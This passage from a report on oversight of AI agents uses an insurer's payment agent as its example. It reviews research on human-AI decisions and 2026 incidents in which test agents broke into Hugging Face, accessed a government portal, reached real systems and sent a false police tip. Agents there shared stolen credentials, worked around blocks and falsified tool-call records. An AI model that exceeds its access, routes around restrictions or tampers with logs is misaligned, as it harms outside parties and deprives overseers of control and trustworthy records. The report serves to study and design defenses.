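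Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which compares a person using AI with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. This is a stricter standard than comparing AI advice with and without explanations, because an explanation can improve a person's decisions and still leave them worse than the AI's own.

| | Results | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
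| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 when participants saw explanations, although the interval begins at zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that explanations give people clues about when the AI fails, but people need feedback to learn which clues matter. For example, an investigator might gradually notice that high scores based mainly on an account being new are often wrong.

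The evidence that feedback helps is promising but indirect. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The conclusion held when Berger and colleagues accounted for the factors recorded in the original review, but they could not account for unrecorded ones. Most studies also reported only average accuracy, which hides any improvement between the first case and the last. In three studies with more detailed data, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had information to learn from.

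Fraud investigators usually get poor feedback. A disputed claim can take months to resolve, and by then the investigator may have forgotten the explanation. If the insurer investigates only claims with high scores, it also rarely discovers which low scores were wrong. The insurer could improve feedback by investigating a small random sample of low-scoring claims and by training staff on past cases that show the correct answer immediately after each decision.

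### From one decision to a long agent run

None of the experiments described above asked people to supervise an agent through a long run, so they are most relevant to single approvals. When Novak approves a payment, there is one proposal and one decision, much as when a radiologist considers a suggested diagnosis. Novak has an advantage over the radiologist because the correct amount is on the invoice. Comparing that amount with the agent's figure is probably more useful than reading a paragraph about why the agent chose it.

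A 40-step agent run is much harder to supervise than a scored claim. An investigator can form an opinion about a claim before seeing the score, but nobody has a prior opinion about what an agent should write in its notes at step 5, so the disagreement that makes people look more closely may never arise. Time is also short, and spending just five seconds on each step of 2,000 such runs a month would take 111 hours.

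Errors are probably also rarer in real use than in these experiments. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of cases in Spillner and colleagues' experiment and a third in the geneticists' experiment. A manager who has approved 500 correct payments in a row has much less reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so the experiments may overestimate how alert people would be at work.

The closest evidence on how well people find errors in agent runs comes from the Who&When benchmark. Its expert labellers knew that every run had failed, but they were still slow and often unsure at first. A supervisor watching a live run does not know whether it will fail and has far less time. The tests of Progent and Prudentia provide little evidence about human reviewers because they used simulated ones.

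The insurer could run its own experiment by planting errors in proposed payments and blocking those payments at the gateway, whatever the reviewer decides. Half of the reviewers' screens would show only the invoice and the amount, and the other half would also show the agent's reasoning. The insurer would compare the two versions by how many planted errors staff caught, how many correct payments they rejected and how long they took.

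Such an experiment needs about 390 planted errors for each type of screen to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share caught. If the insurer plants errors in 1% of 2,000 monthly approvals, the experiment takes more than three years. A separate test session with errors in a fifth of the payments would be much faster, but staff would soon learn to expect errors and would probably catch a larger share than in normal work.

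## Whether records and access limits prevent harm in use

Since reviewers miss many errors, the insurer relies on its gateway and its records to catch some of the rest. Access limits stopped most planted instructions in benchmarks such as AgentDojo, but there the researchers chose the attacks and could count every success. In real use, the insurer wants to know whether fewer or smaller harms occur than would have occurred without the control:

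harm prevented = harm without the control − harm with the control

An insurer that runs the gateway can observe only the last term and has to estimate the one before it.

### Why counting incidents is not enough

Most prevented harms go unseen, and the gateway's list of refusals is a poor measure of them. Suppose the gateway refuses 60 payments in a month and a reviewer finds that 12 of those payments were wrong. The bank would have rejected five of the 12 anyway because the accounts had closed, and the agent later got another three through by splitting them into smaller payments. The gateway therefore prevented only four wrong payments.

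Careful operators also find more of their own incidents. Here are two imaginary insurers:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 100 | 40 |
| Share that somebody notices | 10% | 75% |
| Incidents on record | 10 | 30 |

Insurer B makes fewer than half as many wrong payments as insurer A but records three times as many incidents. If insurer A improves its tracing, its incident count will probably rise at first, even if the tracing reduces harm.

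Operators also choose what to publish. *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI repeatedly disclosed incidents long after they happened. In some cases it had discovered them late, and in others it had decided not to disclose them.

### Five cases from 2026

The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* describes a June case in which another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, while researching public spending on medicines. Agents can therefore break into systems even when their task does not involve hacking.

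The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August that agents in one of its July cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's agents reached real systems in similar tests because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

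| Case | Access the agents had | Limit that failed or was missing | Limit that held | Time until the operator noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A shared service for installing software, but no direct internet | Isolation around that service | Narrow permissions on some stolen credentials | 8 days from the start of the break-in | Theft of credentials, private code and data |
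| Services Australia | The internet | The portal's own access controls | No sign of a wider breach | At least a month | Access to non-public files |
| AISI's tests | The internet, on purpose | No explicit rules about what to avoid online | Not reported, but the attempts failed | Up to three days | None known |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | The internet, by mistake | The block on internet access | Separation from Anthropic's sensitive systems and customer data | About three months for the April cases | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
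| Police tip | Live websites | No rule against submitting forms | The police website's spam filter | 72 days | A false tip that never reached investigators |

The operators in these cases were OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which all develop or test AI models. In at least three of the five cases, they had turned off safeguards that customers normally get. The cases are therefore useful for seeing how controls fail, but not for estimating how often an insurer's agent would cause harm.

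In some of the cases, the receiving organisation's own limit reduced the harm. An insurer can likewise ask its bank to set a separate limit on payments from the agent's account. The bank's limit would still work if the agent, or someone who had taken it over, gained control of the gateway.

### Access limits at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to a cybersecurity test and decided not to stop it.
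- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the service that supplied their software packages. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the routes the agents had used.
- **7 July:** The tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different flaw in the service.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
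- **19 July:** Another alert led to an investigation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The block on direct internet access worked, but one agent that it stopped then reached the internet through the package service. The repairs of 5 and 6 July also closed the routes they were meant to close. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but agents succeeded about 47 hours after it came online. That interval overstates what the repairs achieved, because the cybersecurity tests were paused for part of it.

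Narrow permissions made a clearer difference. One agent obtained a credential for a single Hugging Face machine, which let it read information about that machine, but the system denied its requests for wider lists and stored secrets. Other agents found more powerful credentials and went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. This comparison supports least privilege, although it involves different agents and a single incident.

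Limits on individual agents were also weaker because the agents shared what they found. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. Credentials that work for only one payment, like those the insurer's gateway issues, would be of little use to other agents.

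### The records from Hugging Face

The earlier figure of about 17,600 actions over five days needs two corrections. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), gives it as the number of actions that investigators recovered. They worked from incomplete logs on an outside computer the agents had used, so the agents may have taken many more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that the recovered actions cover about four and a half days, only two and a half of them inside Hugging Face.

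Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and connections between them revealed the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that each of the early probes had looked too minor to escalate. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's final alert.

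Of the five cases, this is the best example of monitoring that led someone to stop an attack, but it is unclear how much further harm it prevented. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended by the morning of 12 July and that activity against Hugging Face had dropped significantly. The agents had also failed to find their main target, information about how the test was scored.

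After the incident, Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial language models, but their safety filters rejected the logs because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually have taken days. An insurer should check before an incident that its analysis tools will accept the kind of log it might need to read.

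The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Language models did most of the reading and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch.

Agents had also falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found falsifications that were small tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding. Either way, the finding supports keeping the payment log out of the agent's reach.

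### How long detection took

Records can reduce harm by helping people stop it sooner. Suppose a fault causes an insurer to make three wrong payments of €480 each every day. If the insurer finds the fault after three days, it has paid out €4,320. If it takes 72 days, as long as Anthropic took to find the false police tip, it has paid out €103,680. Both figures exclude any money it recovers.

AISI was the fastest operator in the table. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July (Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*) and launched an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI quickly declared an incident and ended the tests. The hour is counted from discovery, however, and the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes.

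The people affected may wait even longer to find out. OpenAI learned of the Services Australia breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten weeks after the breach. It emailed a general government mailbox, and the message took another five days to reach the national cyber security centre. The insurer can avoid this kind of delay by keeping an up-to-date list of contacts at its bank, its regulator and the garages it pays.

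### What later log reviews found

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found incidents going back to April, but missed one from January that a wider search later found (SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*). The wider search covered 481 million transcripts (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

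The first search missed the January case because it left out a batch of affected transcripts, so storing the record was not enough. An insurer could also miss a run that was given access to payments by mistake if it searches only the runs it believes had that access. To catch such a run, the insurer should compare the log with the bank statement and flag payments from runs that were not supposed to make any.

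The reviews led to new limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such tool calls before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier would probably not have stopped the false police tip, because the agent was supposed to have access to live websites.

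Anthropic discovered on 28 September that an AI agent had sent police a fake murder tip, dated 18 July, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. The agent's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). A gateway that blocked all form submissions would almost certainly have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked legitimate tests that involved forms.

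The same October report by Anthropic covered other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists four kinds: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms, avoiding requirements for tokens or fees, and using short web addresses to get around other limits. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It then turned off internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detected such behaviour.

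### OpenAI's tests of other safeguards

OpenAI tried to estimate what would have happened at Hugging Face with controls that were not in place. It makes three claims:

- With the harness and standing instructions that its programming product uses, agents' tendency to compromise outside systems can fall to less than 1% of its level in the original kind of test.
- A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.
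- Its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The evidence for the first claim is the closest to an experiment because it compares similar tasks with and without the safeguards. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident and describes the results as preliminary. The test also changes the harness and the instructions together, so it does not show how much an access limit would help on its own.

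The other two claims are about detection. An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter as much as the new monitor if false alarms are rare.

Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether the safeguards worked, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded this. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that independent investigations should examine whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes of an incident.

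### Side effects of the controls

A control that silently stops working can be worse than none, because people rely on it. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. One setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the failure did not appear in the logs.

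The insurer should therefore control its gateway and its log separately but test them together. Every day, it could attempt a forbidden payment to a dummy account and check that the gateway blocks the payment and the log records the blocked attempt.

Access limits also prevent useful work. While internet access is off, Anthropic cannot test how its agents behave on live websites, where several of these problems appeared. Hugging Face had a similar problem with commercial models, whose filters were meant to stop attackers but also blocked people investigating an attack.

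Blocking an agent can also make it look for another route. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task. OpenAI's data suggest that impossible tasks make this worse. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

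If an insurer's gateway blocks a payment to a new account and the agent has been instructed to settle every claim by Friday, the agent has a reason to try smaller amounts, another tool or another agent. The insurer can give it a permitted way to stop, such as marking the claim "needs a person", and count that as a successful outcome. The insurer should also treat several blocked calls in one run as an alarm, since the gateway may not cover the next attempt.

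### What a field test would need

None of these accounts compares similar agents in live use with and without a control, though a few give a rate. In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne unofficially summarizes an Anthropic system card, reporting that the company's monitoring found models getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Comparing these figures can't show the value of a limit, because the tasks, models, units and detection methods were all different.

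The insurer could make a better comparison by introducing a control in stages. For example, it could randomly choose half of its claims teams to get a new check that compares payments with invoices, and give it to the others several months later. It would have to count wrong payments the same way for both groups, by auditing a random sample of payments or matching them all to invoices afterwards. If it relied on the gateway's log, the group with the new check would appear to make more mistakes simply because the check found more of them.

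Whether such a test is practical depends on how rare the harm is. The table shows how many payments each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a control halves the rate of harm. It assumes that the insurer makes 10,000 payments a month, split equally between the groups, and that payments are independent.

| Harm | Rate without the control | Rate with the control | Payments needed per group | Time needed |
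|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong payment | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 23,500 | About 5 months |
| Serious breach | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | About 4.7 million | About 78 years |

Mistakes by the same team or on the same type of claim tend to cluster, so a real test would need more payments than this. But a large insurer could still find out within about a year whether a check reduces ordinary wrong payments.

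No single insurer could do the same for serious breaches. Several insurers could combine their data, but they would need to agree on what counts as an incident and report how many runs they searched, what access those runs had and how they looked for problems. They could also record near misses, such as an attempted payment to an attacker's account that only the bank's payment limit stopped. Near misses are more common than losses, but the number recorded also depends on how carefully each insurer looks.
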